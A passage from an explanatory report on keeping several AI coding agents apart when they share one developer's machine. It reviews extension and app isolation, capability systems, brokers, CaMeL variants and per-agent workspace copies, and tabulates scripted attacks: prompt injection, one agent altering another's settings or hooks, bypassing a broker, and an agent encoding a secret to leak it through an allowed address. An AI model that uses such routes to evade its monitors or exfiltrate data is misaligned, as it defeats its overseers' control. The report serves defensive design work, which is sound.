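Barth and colleagues mainly wanted to stop hostile websites from exploiting careless extensions, but their isolated worlds also keep extensions apart. Boodman (2010) explains in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* that isolated worlds separate every JavaScript program with access to a page, so that one program's powers don't accidentally leak to another.

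Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested the design on 100 extensions, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random. They found 70 flaws in 40 extensions. Only three extensions had flaws in their content scripts, which they took as evidence that isolated worlds worked well. Permissions significantly reduced the severity of half the flaws in the core.

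Separating the components was less reliable, and would have protected 62% of the extensions if isolated worlds had failed. The developers of the rest had undone this protection, deliberately or by accident. Thirty-one extensions had flaws because their developers had ignored at least one of two simple but optional precautions. Carlini and colleagues therefore wanted browsers to make good practice compulsory, and calculated that banning two unsafe ways of loading scripts would have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe flaws.

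The study excluded malicious extensions because stopping them requires other methods, such as warnings and scans of the extension store. A permission list limits what an extension can do, but a user may still grant a malicious extension everything it requests.

### What did Firefox's users lose?

In August 2015, Mozilla announced that Firefox would adopt WebExtensions, an add-on system largely compatible with Chrome's. Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* calls the old model "extremely permissive" and gives several reasons to end it. Add-ons depended on Firefox's internal code, so improvements to the browser could break them, and broken add-ons sometimes delayed new versions. Mozilla also wanted to split Firefox into several processes, speed up reviews and protect users from malware. Security was only one of the reasons, and Mozilla might not have accepted the disruption for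 security alone.

In the same announcement, Mozilla admitted that many add-ons "cannot possibly be built" with the replacements then available. It expected to retire the old model within 12 to 18 months, but took 27. According to Mozilla's *The Road to Firefox 57* (2017), version 57 was the first to support only WebExtensions. It came out on 14 November 2017.

A few months before Firefox stopped supporting legacy add-ons, 3,633 add-ons, about 19% of those on Mozilla's site, were compatible, according to Fudzilla's *Firefox to stop supporting legacy add-ons*. By late September, almost 5,000 had migrated, according to Mozilla's *WebExtensions in Firefox 57* (2017). Mozilla told users that most popular add-ons already worked, so most people should notice no change.

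The change was large for some people. In the comments on Mozilla's September post, one user complained of losing the only working connection between Firefox and a password manager. Another refused to install version 57 and advised clients, friends and family to do the same, which would eventually have left them without security fixes. Developers objected that Mozilla hadn't yet supplied functions they needed to rebuild their add-ons, and other commenters replied that developers had been given two years' notice.

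Mozilla planned to remove all old-style add-ons from its site in October 2018. Ghacks' *Firefox Legacy Add-on removal from Mozilla AMO* lists add-ons that would be removed, including the download manager DownThemAll, every full theme, and Classic Theme Restorer, which many people used to keep the browser's earlier look.

### What do extensions still share?

Even with WebExtensions, if a user lets two extensions work on the same page, each can change what the other reads there. If a translation extension garbles a price, the currency converter will convert the wrong number. Neither extension has accessed the other's memory or exceeded its own permissions. The page has the same role as the project folder in the web shop.

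Extensions also share some of the browser's settings. In Firefox 57, Mozilla let them read the current home page so that they could detect whether the user or another extension had changed it. Firefox also began to show in its preferences when an extension had changed the home page or the page that opens in a new tab. It can do this because extensions make these changes through the browser, which records which extension made each one. When two agents edit a settings file under one account, the file has no record of which agent made each change.

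### Separate identities on Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, is based on Linux. It uses Linux's accounts unusually, normally giving each app its own, so the kernel can tell apart two apps that belong to the same person. Each app also has a private folder that other apps can't normally read or change.

For years, Android also had a common storage area where an app with permission could read, and often change, files that other apps had left. In 2019, Android 10 introduced scoped storage, which limits this access, and Android 11 made it compulsory for apps designed for that version or later. An app can now use its own files freely, but it needs permission to read other apps' photos, videos and music. For most other documents, the user picks a file or folder in a window that Android controls, and the app gets access only to that file or folder.

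File managers and backup programs can request much wider access because they would be useless without it. A coding agent has similar needs, at least within a project. If a user gave two agents the same project folder through Android's folder-selection window, the agents could again change each other's files.

### When one app acts for another

Apps with separate accounts could still send each other requests for help. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a task for an app without it. For example, the user may have allowed the first app to switch on location tracking, but not the second.

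They examined 872 Android apps: 16 that came with the system, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. Of these, 320 (37%) had permissions for sensitive resources and also accepted requests from other apps without requiring a permission. These apps were at risk but not necessarily flawed. The researchers then looked more closely at the system apps and confirmed 15 flaws in five of them. Android's developers confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

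Felt and colleagues argued that app developers couldn't be relied on to prevent this, because most aren't security experts and misuse of an app's permissions usually harms the user, not the app. In a random sample of 50 apps that accepted outside requests, only one checked a caller's permissions to protect the kind of component the researchers were studying. An agent's vendor has more at stake, since a well-known misuse would damage its reputation, but the user would still suffer the direct harm.

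Their solution, IPC Inspection, puts the check in the operating system. IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages that programs send each other. When one app sends another a message, the system reduces the recipient's permissions:

**Recipient's permissions after the message = recipient's permissions before ∩ sender's permissions**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the recipient keeps only the permissions that both apps have. If a request passes through several apps, the last one keeps only the permissions they all have. An agent's worst-case authority in a shared environment is a union, which grows with every peer it can influence. IPC Inspection replaces that union with an intersection, so passing a request through more apps can never add permissions.

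But an intersection of permissions can be empty. In the earlier example with three agents, A can only edit and B can only connect to the internet, so B could do neither on A's behalf. Biba disliked a similar rule for much the same reason. Felt and colleagues handled this by starting a new copy of the app for each request that needed reduced permissions, while the copy the user was using kept its permissions. They also suggested asking the user to restore a permission temporarily when a request needed it.

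Their prototype stopped all the attacks they had built against the system apps, but it didn't cover cases where an app saved a request in storage and carried it out later with its full permissions. Felt and colleagues expected this to be rare among phone apps. It is routine among coding agents, because one agent often writes a file that another reads in a later session. For the defense to work with coding agents, the operating system would have to track who wrote each file as well as who sent each message.

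### Do editors separate their extensions?

Many coding agents are available as extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. VS Code runs extensions in a process called the extension host. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* explains that this process has the same permissions as VS Code itself. An extension can therefore read and write files, connect to the internet, start other programs and change a project's settings.

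The extension host separates extensions from the editor's interface. An older copy of Microsoft's *Extensibility Principles and Patterns* gives performance and compatibility as the reasons. But Microsoft's current security documentation describes no permission list for each extension or barrier protecting one extension's files from other extensions.

Microsoft concentrates on keeping bad extensions out. Since version 1.97, VS Code has asked users whether they trust a publisher when they first install an extension from that publisher. Microsoft scans new extensions and updates for malware, and runs them in an isolated virtual machine to check how they behave. It can block a malicious extension and automatically remove it from users' computers. Companies can restrict which extensions their staff install.

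These measures are valuable, but like Mozilla's old review process, they mainly assess one extension at a time. They can also miss an honest developer's mistakes. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers had found security flaws in four VS Code extensions with more than 125 million combined installations.

For the web shop, this means a peer doesn't have to contain a language model. Suppose the reviewer runs as a VS Code extension alongside another extension that formats code. The formatter has no approval prompts or list of protected files, but it can change any of the reviewer's settings that VS Code itself can change.

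### Who could separate agents?

Google and Mozilla decided how extensions and apps would be isolated, so developers didn't have to agree on it among themselves. Each company could enforce its rules because it controlled a platform and could block programs that broke them. No vendor of a coding agent controls all the places where its competitors' agents run.

A company that makes a code editor could start with the editor's extensions. If Microsoft introduced separate permissions for extensions in VS Code, dozens of tools would have to adapt. But extensions can start other programs, and the editor would need the operating system's help to limit those. The editor also couldn't control an agent running in a separate terminal window. Microsoft also sells its own agent, so competitors would have reason to check whether its rules treated their agents fairly. Microsoft already disables two rival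 agents by default where Copilot's managed controls apply.

Companies and individual developers can build the separation themselves. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* recommends running agents in development containers, giving them access only to the files they need, and managing credentials separately. But someone has to set this up and maintain it for each project, and the findings of Carlini and colleagues suggest that many people will skip an optional precaution.

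The makers of desktop operating systems are in the best position to separate agents, because every local agent, whether in an editor or a terminal, runs on their software. They could give each agent its own identity at installation, as Android does for apps, and apply that identity to every program the agent starts. Ownership checks could then distinguish the writer agent from the reviewer agent without the developer managing separate accounts.

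Permissions for coding agents would be harder to define than the ones Google and Mozilla defined for browser extensions. A browser can offer extensions a fairly short list of functions, such as reading bookmarks, but a coding agent has to run compilers, tests and scripts that nobody can list in advance. An operating system also couldn't easily stop running older command-line tools, as Firefox stopped loading older add-ons, because developers depend on too many of them. A more modest start would be to protect each agent's configuration and credentials from the other agents and leave the code shared, much as Chrome's extensions have separate memory but work on the same page.

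## What would capability-based designs change?

Sandboxes and deny lists usually leave an agent with all the permissions of the developer's account except the ones they remove. In a capability-based design, the agent has no permissions by default, and someone must grant each one it needs.

### One edit, done both ways

Suppose the writer in the web shop has to change the file that calculates discounts. On an ordinary computer, its program passes the file's path to the operating system to open the file for writing. The kernel opens it because the developer's account has write permission, and it would open the reviewer's settings for the same reason.

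Agents get ambient authority from the developer's account. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that its user exercises but does not select. The paper compares it to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through.

Now suppose the writer has no ambient authority. Before it starts, a trusted program opens the discount file and passes the writer a reference to it, which the writer uses to edit the file. The reference is a capability because it identifies one object and carries the right to use it. The writer has no reference to the reviewer's settings, and it can't open them even if it knows their path, because the kernel no longer opens files for it by path.

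The writer can't forge a reference either. On Unix, it would receive the capability as a number, say 4, which refers to an entry in a table the kernel keeps. It can try other numbers, but they work only if it has been given access to the objects they refer to. A prompt injection could still make the writer ruin the discount file, but it couldn't make the writer change the reviewer's settings.

### What Miller, Yee and Shapiro add

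A capability both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program can't name something without also presenting that right. With access lists, a program names a file and the system separately looks up the program's rights to it. Many security researchers considered capabilities just another way to store Lampson's access matrix. In that view, an ordinary system keeps each column of the matrix with its file, as a list of who may use it, and a capability system keeps each row with its program. Miller and colleagues argue that this comparison overlooks the difference in how programs refer to things.

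With a capability-based design, Hardy's compiler could have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from each customer for the debugging output. Customers had no right to write to the billing file, so they would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler. Miller and colleagues add that capabilities make such mistakes avoidable but don't guarantee that programmers avoid them. If a program tries every capability it holds until one works, someone can still confuse it.

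Capabilities also limit how power spreads between programs. Alice can give Bob a capability only if she holds it and already has a way to reach Bob. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs, nothing they do can create one.

Alice can also give Bob access that she can later take back. She gives him a reference to a small forwarding program that passes his requests on to a file, instead of a direct reference to the file. When she switches off the forwarder, Bob's reference stops working, and so does any copy he gave to someone else.

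Capability-based designs don't help if the developer hands out capabilities that are too broad. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each receive a capability for the whole project folder, which contains the reviewer's settings. The writer is then allowed to change those settings. To prevent this, the developer would have to hand out separate capabilities for the source code and the settings.

### Capsicum, a working system

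In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. They argued that file permissions protect users from each other, but a modern browser also needs protection between its own parts, which all act for the same user. Coding agents similarly act for the same user.

Unix already has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, the kind of number described above, which it can pass to other programs. Watson and colleagues made two additions:

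- **Capability mode.** Once a program enters this mode, neither it nor any program it starts can leave. The kernel refuses requests that refer to things by system-wide names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses.
- **Limited descriptors.** An ordinary descriptor carries more rights than its name suggests. A program that opened a file only for reading may still be able to change the file's permissions, for example. Capsicum attaches a selection from about 60 rights to each descriptor, and a program can pass on the same rights or fewer, never more.

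A capability can also cover a folder and everything below it. The kernel then refuses any path that leads upwards out of that folder. Watson and colleagues made this rule stricter than a single folder capability would need, because two cooperating sandboxes, or one sandbox with two such capabilities, could otherwise rearrange the folders while the kernel was checking a path.

The amount of code needed to adapt a program varied a lot. Tcpdump, which displays network traffic, took about ten lines. The compression program gzip took 409, which made its source code about 16% longer. Google's Chromium browser, a program of 4.3 million lines, took only about 100, but Google had already divided it into separate processes.

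Even small changes had unexpected effects. Tcpdump could no longer look up the names of other computers, because a library it used didn't try to open a settings file until tcpdump was already in capability mode and couldn't open it. Gzip seemed faster until Watson and colleagues found that its compression setting wasn't reaching the sandboxed part. Sandboxing actually added about 2.4 milliseconds to each gzip run.

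### When a name leads to a different object

In *Names Are Not Objects*, from October 2026, Daniel Commey applied some of these ideas to coding agents. Commey argues that many published failures of agents have one cause. A check approves a name, and a later step connects that name to an object that nobody checked. The repairs to how Cursor and Claude Code recognise protected files were largely about one form of this problem, in which a file has several names. Commey identifies five:

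| What the check examines | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| A file's path | The file that the operating system opens |
| The text of a command | What the program does with all its options |
| A repository's files | Commands that Git runs because of settings in them |
| A file in the workspace | Something that another tool later runs because of that file |
| A request that someone approved | The action that runs, perhaps after the file has changed |

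The fourth row describes a handoff in which a rule may classify a file as harmless project material by its name, while an editor identifies it by its contents and runs it.

A capability avoids the gap in the first row because the program opens the object once and keeps using that same object. Commey extends the principle to the other rows. The system must find the object, decide whether the agent may use it, and then use only that object.

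### The broker

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, puts each agent in a cell, a sandbox where the agent can't even read its own project. It can load its own program, read its signing key, see basic information such as file sizes, and connect to a broker, the trusted program that does everything else for it. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the agent's program and any code the agent writes.

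When the writer wants to edit the discount file, it sends the broker a signed request. The broker then works through six stages:

1. It checks that the signature belongs to a known agent and that the request is recent and not a repeat.
2. It follows any links and alternative names to find the actual file, program or network address.
3. It applies the policy, which allows the action, refuses it or requires approval.
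4. If the policy requires approval, it waits for a person to decide.
5. It carries out the action, checking again that it has reached the same object.
6. It records the result in a signed log. For an allowed action, it also makes an entry before starting.

Every program under the developer's account can connect to the broker, so the broker uses signatures to tell the agents apart. Each agent, such as the writer or the reviewer, signs with its own key, so the agents don't need separate accounts.

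If an agent asks the broker to run a program such as a test, the program runs in a second sandbox that the broker builds from the same policy. The program has no network access and can't start other programs. It also can't ask for approval, so the sandbox blocks anything that would need approval.

The reviewer sees the object the broker found, so if a harmless-looking name leads to a file of passwords, the approval request names the password file. Each approval applies to one agent, one request and one object, works once, and expires after ten minutes. When the agent uses it, the broker finds the object again and compares it with the one the reviewer saw. For a Git commit, the approval also covers the exact content the agent had prepared, so the agent can't add another file afterwards.

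A component that checks every access, which security engineers call a reference monitor, works only if programs can't bypass it. Commey tested this by running the broker without the cells' sandboxes. In ten attacks, the agent's program bypassed the broker and acted directly. All ten succeeded without the sandboxes, and none succeeded with them on.

Users of this design have to trust the kernel and its sandbox, the broker and its settings, the person who writes the policy, and the person who approves requests. The system's own trusted code is 3,164 lines long, excluding libraries, which is short enough for a person to read in full, unlike the code of a modern coding agent.

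### The results of 74 scripted attacks

Commey wrote 74 attacks and ran them against the full system and two simpler defences. One was an allowlist, which permits only listed commands and network addresses and checks paths as text. The other added a command sandbox, similar to those in today's agents, to the allowlist. Commey judged whether each attack had succeeded by its actual effect, such as a changed file or a secret that reached a server.

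| Type of attack | Number | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded against the allowlist and sandbox | Succeeded against the full system | Held for review by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handoffs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
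| Misuse of approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Going around the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2** | **14** |

Eleven of these attacks target signed requests and approvals, which the simpler defences don't have, so those defences could not stop them. Of the other 63 attacks, the allowlist still fails to stop 55, the allowlist with a sandbox misses 45, and the full system misses two. In both, the agent disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed. The broker controls where data goes but can't recognise every way of encoding a secret.

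The eight handoffs are the most relevant to a shared environment. The simpler defences stopped none of them, even with the sandbox, which doesn't apply when another program uses the file later. The full system blocked three and held five for review, including a change to another agent's project settings.

When Commey removed the approval step, all five succeeded, so the reviewer's attention matters a great deal. The system helps by showing the reviewer the real object and asking for approval fairly seldom. In a separate test of ordinary work, it asked eight times in 46 operations. Commey didn't study how well people answer these requests, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives little reason to be optimistic.

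The same test measured how much work the agent could still do. The full system completed 43 of the 46 operations, which included editing files, running tests and recording changes. It completed only four of seven longer workflows. It failed to set up an isolated Python environment, run a build that starts other programs, and record edits with a Git shortcut that skips the usual preparation step. Speed was less of a problem. A simple request took about four milliseconds, and starting a Python program took 26 milliseconds instead of eight.

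While building the system, Commey found and fixed eight flaws in it, seven of which were gaps between names and objects. In one, an approval stayed valid after the name on it came to refer to a different file. These flaws are good evidence for the diagnosis, but they also suggest that more such gaps may remain.

Commey built both the system and its tests, so the attacks probably fit the design better than an outsider's would. The tests used scripts instead of a real agent and covered only one small Python project. The system runs only on macOS. A Linux version would need a different way to protect individual files, because Linux's main tool for this can't exclude particular files from a folder it grants access to.

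Each agent in the tests also had its own workspace, so the tests provide little evidence about two agents sharing one folder. The broker handles one request at a time, and some of its guarantees depend on no outside program changing the workspace in the meantime. In the web shop, the developer's editor or an agent running without a cell could make such a change. The test with another agent's settings only checked whether the change had reached the file, and no second agent ran.

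This is also not a pure capability system, because although an agent starts without ambient authority, the broker allows access to any file in the workspace unless a rule covers it. The 26 default rules name the settings folders of VS Code, JetBrains' editors, Cursor and Claude Code, among others. As with any deny list, a new tool's settings would need a new rule. Commey reduces the problem by identifying some kinds of folder by the files that make them dangerous, so renaming the folder doesn't bypass the rule. But no rule can separate safe edits to a test or build script from harmful ones, and the edited script will run the next time someone builds the project.

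### Capabilities that expire

An agent may need a capability for only part of a task. Suppose the writer is adding discount codes and briefly needs to edit the tax calculation. With most permission systems, it could keep editing the tax file until the session ended.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a system called PORTICO that withdraws such access. The developer's task description lists in advance which extra files the agent may request and which event ends each permission, such as a passing test. The agent can request permissions on that list but can't add to it. When the event occurs, the system removes the permission from the options shown to the model and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Miller's forwarder works in much the same way.

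Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks, but PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while the other version allowed them all. The tests were small, and PORTICO works only if every action passes through it and it correctly identifies what each action affects.

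In a shared environment, expiring capabilities would shorten the time one agent has to influence another. They wouldn't undo what the agent had already written, so a changed setting would still be there when the reviewer next started.

### CaMeL: capabilities attached to data

Capsicum and PORTICO control which things an agent can use. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, also tracks the data that passes through an agent. Its capabilities are labels on pieces of data, unlike the references in Capsicum. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, each label records where a value came from and who may read it.

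Suppose the developer asks an agent to summarise a bug report and send the summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model sees the developer's request but not the bug report, and writes a short program that fetches the report, has it summarised and sends the summary. The other model reads the report and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools. Instructions that a stranger has hidden in the report may spoil the summary, but they can't add a step to the program. Before the program sends anything, CaMeL checks the summary's labels to see whether the colleague may read everything that went into it.

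According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. But protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect a group of them, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent gives tasks to others. For example, a coordinating agent might put the bug summary into its request to a messaging agent. The coordinator treats the summary as untrusted data, but the messaging agent treats the whole request as its user's instructions. Its planning model therefore reads the stranger's text as if the developer had written it, even though each agent has followed its own rules. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with two or more agents loses CaMeL's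 guarantee as soon as one of its tools returns untrusted data.

Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The software blocks a request if anything in the instruction channel depends on a tool's output. Labels stay attached when data moves between agents.

They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks in each set-up:

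| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The improvement from 0.2% to zero is small, but every attack that got through separately protected agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. The average without protection comes mostly from older models. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, but 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. They also set no rules about who may read which data, so these figures measure the effect of separating planning from data but don't test the labels' main purpose.

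Both versions made the agents less useful. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before it received any results. This could be a serious problem in programming, where an agent's next step often depends on the error from a failed test.

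Other researchers are working on CaMeL's weaknesses. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before it runs, which lets them enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a drastic step. A plan that breaks a rule goes back to the model for repair before any tools run. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL can label a value as trusted even when untrusted data influenced it indirectly by determining which part of a program ran. They built an alternative with a formally verified interpreter and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Multi-CaMeL still has the labelling problem because it uses CaMeL's software.

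The gap is larger for agents that share a project folder. Multi-CaMeL covers agents that call each other directly, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave independent peers and shared storage to future work. They suggest a general principle, that information shouldn't become more trusted just by moving from one agent to another. Applying it to the web shop would mean labeling files, and perhaps single lines, and preserving the labels when editors and Git rewrite those files.

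### Don't development tools need broad access?

Compilers, package managers and test runners are built to read files all over the computer, start other programs and save temporary data in the home folder. If an agent starts with no access, many of these tools will fail, and developers may respond by switching the protection off. Capsicum's problems with tcpdump and gzip support this objection, as do the three workflows that Commey's system couldn't complete.

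*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some contrary evidence. In its system, TACIT, an agent writes each action as a short program in Scala. The compiler tracks which capabilities the program uses and, if any isn't allowed, rejects the program before it runs. On 300 real software problems, the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better with TACIT than without it.

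So agents can use capabilities with little loss of performance, but the result applies less to compilers and test runners. When a TACIT program starts an external command, the compiler cannot control what that command does, so protection depends entirely on a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for important uses.

Some of the lost work also comes from how a particular system is built. Commey stopped programs from starting other programs because macOS had no reliable way to end them all when the request ended. Commey notes that a Linux feature for grouping processes could do this, which might make ordinary builds possible.

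The objection is strongest against very narrow capabilities, such as one for each file a compiler reads, but capabilities can be broader. A developer could give a build access to the whole source folder, a place for temporary files and the address of a package server, but not to other agents' settings and credentials. A Codex permission profile can already express similar limits as rules about paths. Most builds have no reason to write to another agent's settings, so blocking this should break far fewer tools than starting with no access at all, as long as those settings are stored outside the places where the build needs to write.

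## What does isolating the workspace solve, and what still crosses?

Deny lists and capabilities limit what an agent can do to files that other programs also use. Isolation gives the agent a different set of files to work on. Developers use the word for two designs that protect different things:

- **One common boundary.** All the agents run in the same container or virtual machine, with the project inside. This protects the rest of the computer but doesn't protect the agents from one another.
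- **Separate copies.** Each agent works on its own copy of the project, and its changes reach the others only through a controlled merge. This protects both the computer and the other agents until the merge.

In the web shop, either design can keep the writer away from the developer's tax records, but only separate copies keep it away from the settings that the reviewer will load.

### One boundary around all the agents

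A development container is a typical shared boundary. In the set-up Anthropic described on 20 November 2026, Claude Code, the terminal and the build tools run inside the container, and the developer's editor connects to it from outside. The container uses the project folder on the developer's disk, so Claude Code's edits appear there immediately.

If the developer installs the reviewer in the same container, the two agents still share a project folder and usually an account. The container limits what each agent can do, so it also limits the most any agent could do by influencing the others. But the agents can still influence each other in all the same ways as before.

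The project folder also connects the container to programs outside it. If the developer runs Git or a second editor directly on the computer, those programs load whatever configuration the agents left in the folder. Docker, which makes widely used container software, can run an agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, but this stronger boundary doesn't prevent the problem if the developer shares the live project folder with that machine. In that case, Docker's *Isolation layers* warns, "There is no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem." Docker advises reviewing the changed files before committing, building or opening the project, and checking Git's hooks separately because Git's usual list of changes leaves them out.

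A shared boundary also does little to protect the credentials inside it. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that if an agent runs without its usual restrictions in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including the agent's own login. Both companies recommend running an agent this way only for projects the developer trusts. If two vendors' agents share the container, a malicious project could send out both logins.

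The boundary also has to enclose the whole agent. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude Code's tool servers and hooks run outside it. A container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program can enclose all of them. A project often contains the definition of its own development container, so anyone who can edit such a project can change the next container. Anthropic therefore advises companies to deliver binding rules from outside the project.

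### A separate copy for each agent

Zhao's Aegis OS shows how separate copies work in detail. Suppose the writer has to add discount codes:

1. **Copy.** Aegis OS gives the writer a private copy of the project and keeps a second copy, the baseline, as a record of the starting point.
2. **Work.** The writer edits files and runs tests in a sandbox that lets it change its own copy but not the live project. It needs no approval for this.
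3. **Produce a change set.** Aegis OS compares the writer's copy with the baseline and lists the files that the writer added, changed or deleted. It doesn't matter whether the writer used an editing tool or a script.
4. **Check.** Aegis OS looks for conflicts with other agents' work and for changes that need a person's attention. It can also run a test.
5. **Merge.** If the change set passes, Aegis OS applies it to the live project. If any part fails, it applies none of it.

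The conflict check compares three versions of each file: the baseline, the live version and the writer's version. If only the writer has changed the file, Aegis OS takes the writer's version. If another agent has changed different lines, it combines the two. If both have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it stops and reports the line numbers.

Two changes can also merge without a text conflict and still break the program. The writer might rename the function that calculates discounts while the reviewer adds a call to it under the old name. To catch this, Aegis OS can combine the changes in the agent's private copy and run a compiler or test there before changing the live project.

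Zhao tried the merge with three agents that changed the same file. When they wrote to the file directly, the last agent overwrote the work of the other two. When each agent worked on a separate copy, all three changes survived and the program passed its tests. The merge also caught all ten same-line conflicts and, with the compiler check, all ten cases of a renamed function.

Zhao then ran 80 attacks, and none succeeded against Aegis OS. Against a sandbox modelled on those of Claude Code and Codex, which edit the live project directly, 48 succeeded without network access and 68 with it. That comparison favours Aegis OS, because 30 of the 48 only damaged or overwrote files in the live project, where an in-place sandbox deliberately allows writing. Zhao wrote the attacks to test particular parts of the system, and accepts that they can't rule out a bypass nobody thought of.

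Working in copies of the workspace could also reduce the number of approval prompts. Zhao applied several approval rules to the records of 52 real sessions from one organisation, which contained 28,087 tool calls. Asking before every change would have interrupted 53% of the calls, while asking at each merge would have interrupted 5%. Aegis OS, which also lets the developer approve a type of action for a limited time, would have interrupted about 1%.

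All of this depends on the agents working through Aegis OS, so the developer has to switch off or intercept the agents' own tools for editing files and running commands. An agent started without Aegis OS can still change the live project.

Other researchers have built parts of this design into the file system. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives each agent a branch of the project that the other agents can't see, and either applies all of that agent's changes together or discards them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also gives agents isolated views of a shared workspace but leaves other systems to handle conflicts and integration.

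### What should the merge reject or send to a person?

A conflict check finds disagreements between agents, but a harmful configuration change may not conflict with anything. If the writer adds a hook to a file that no other agent has changed, the two versions merge without a conflict.

Aegis OS therefore sends some changes to a person for review even when the developer has given a standing approval for merges. These include changes to Git's hooks and settings, automated builds, build scripts, package lists and editor tasks. Ten of Zhao's attacks tried to merge such changes under a standing approval, and Aegis OS held all ten for review. When Zhao switched off only this check, all ten went through. Docker recommends reviewing similar files, as well as the settings of AI agents.

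For a shared environment, a reasonable policy would be:

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anything outside the agent's copy | Reject | The task doesn't need it |
| Git's hooks and repository settings | Reject | They aren't part of the project's tracked files, and the developer can change them directly |
| Project settings that loosen an agent's permissions or sandbox | Reject | The developer can make these choices outside the project |
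| Other hooks, tool servers and editor tasks | Send to a person | Another program may run them with more power |
| Build scripts, installation commands, automated builds and container definitions | Send to a person | Agents often have good reason to edit them, but they run elsewhere later |
| Instruction files | Send to a person, with the changed lines marked | Several vendors' agents may follow them |

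Someone can leave this list incomplete too, but one list at the merge covers every agent. The check also runs on the result of the agent's work, so it doesn't depend on predicting what a shell command will write.

A forgotten file still appears in the change set, where a person may notice it, unless a standing approval allows the merge without review. It would be safer to limit standing approvals to named folders, such as those for source code and tests, and have a person review everything else. The agents must not be able to edit this policy.

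On many projects, an automated build starts as soon as someone uploads a branch to the code-hosting site, before anyone merges it. If the branch changes the build itself, a check that waits for the merge may come too late.

### Terok's quarantine

Terok, an open-source system from a German research centre, puts its check before that upload. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) want agents to work for long periods without step-by-step approval. They treat the model, the instructions it reads and the code it writes as untrusted, but trust the computer, its kernel and the software that enforces the isolation.

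Terok has four safeguards:

- **Container.** Each task runs in its own container, or in a small virtual machine as an experimental option.
- **Network.** A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless they are on the task's list of permitted destinations. The developer can allow or refuse a new destination from a notification.
- **Credentials.** Passwords and keys stay outside the container. When the agent contacts its model provider, for example, software outside intercepts the request and inserts the real key.
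- **Repository.** Each task gets its own intermediate Git repository. The agent can record and upload changes there, but only the developer can forward them to the project's main repository.

Vyskočil and colleagues started with the container and expected it to be enough. They added the other safeguards when they saw that an agent in a container could still misuse its credentials and its access to the network and the shared repository.

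In the web shop, the writer's changes would stay in the writer's intermediate repository until the developer reviewed them and forwarded them to the main repository. The developer would then choose when to pass the new version to the reviewer. The developer can check the finished result without following every step, but Vyskočil and colleagues concede that this check is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is trying to hide something.

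Terok can run Claude Code, Codex and Copilot's command-line agent without modifying them, so it doesn't depend on the vendors' cooperation. Vyskočil and colleagues describe Terok's design and implementation but report no measurements of its security or its effect on developers' work.

### Why are Git worktrees only partly separate?

Many developers already give each agent a Git worktree, an extra folder of working files attached to an existing repository. The writer and the reviewer can then work on different branches without overwriting each other's edits.

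The folders, which Git calls worktrees, still belong to one repository. Each has its own record of which version it contains and which changes are ready to commit, but Git's manual describes a new worktree as "sharing everything except working directory specific files such as HEAD, index, etc." The worktrees share the project's history and most of its branch names. They also share the repository's settings by default, though developers can turn on separate settings for each worktree. A Git command the writer runs in one worktree can therefore affect what Git does in the reviewer's.

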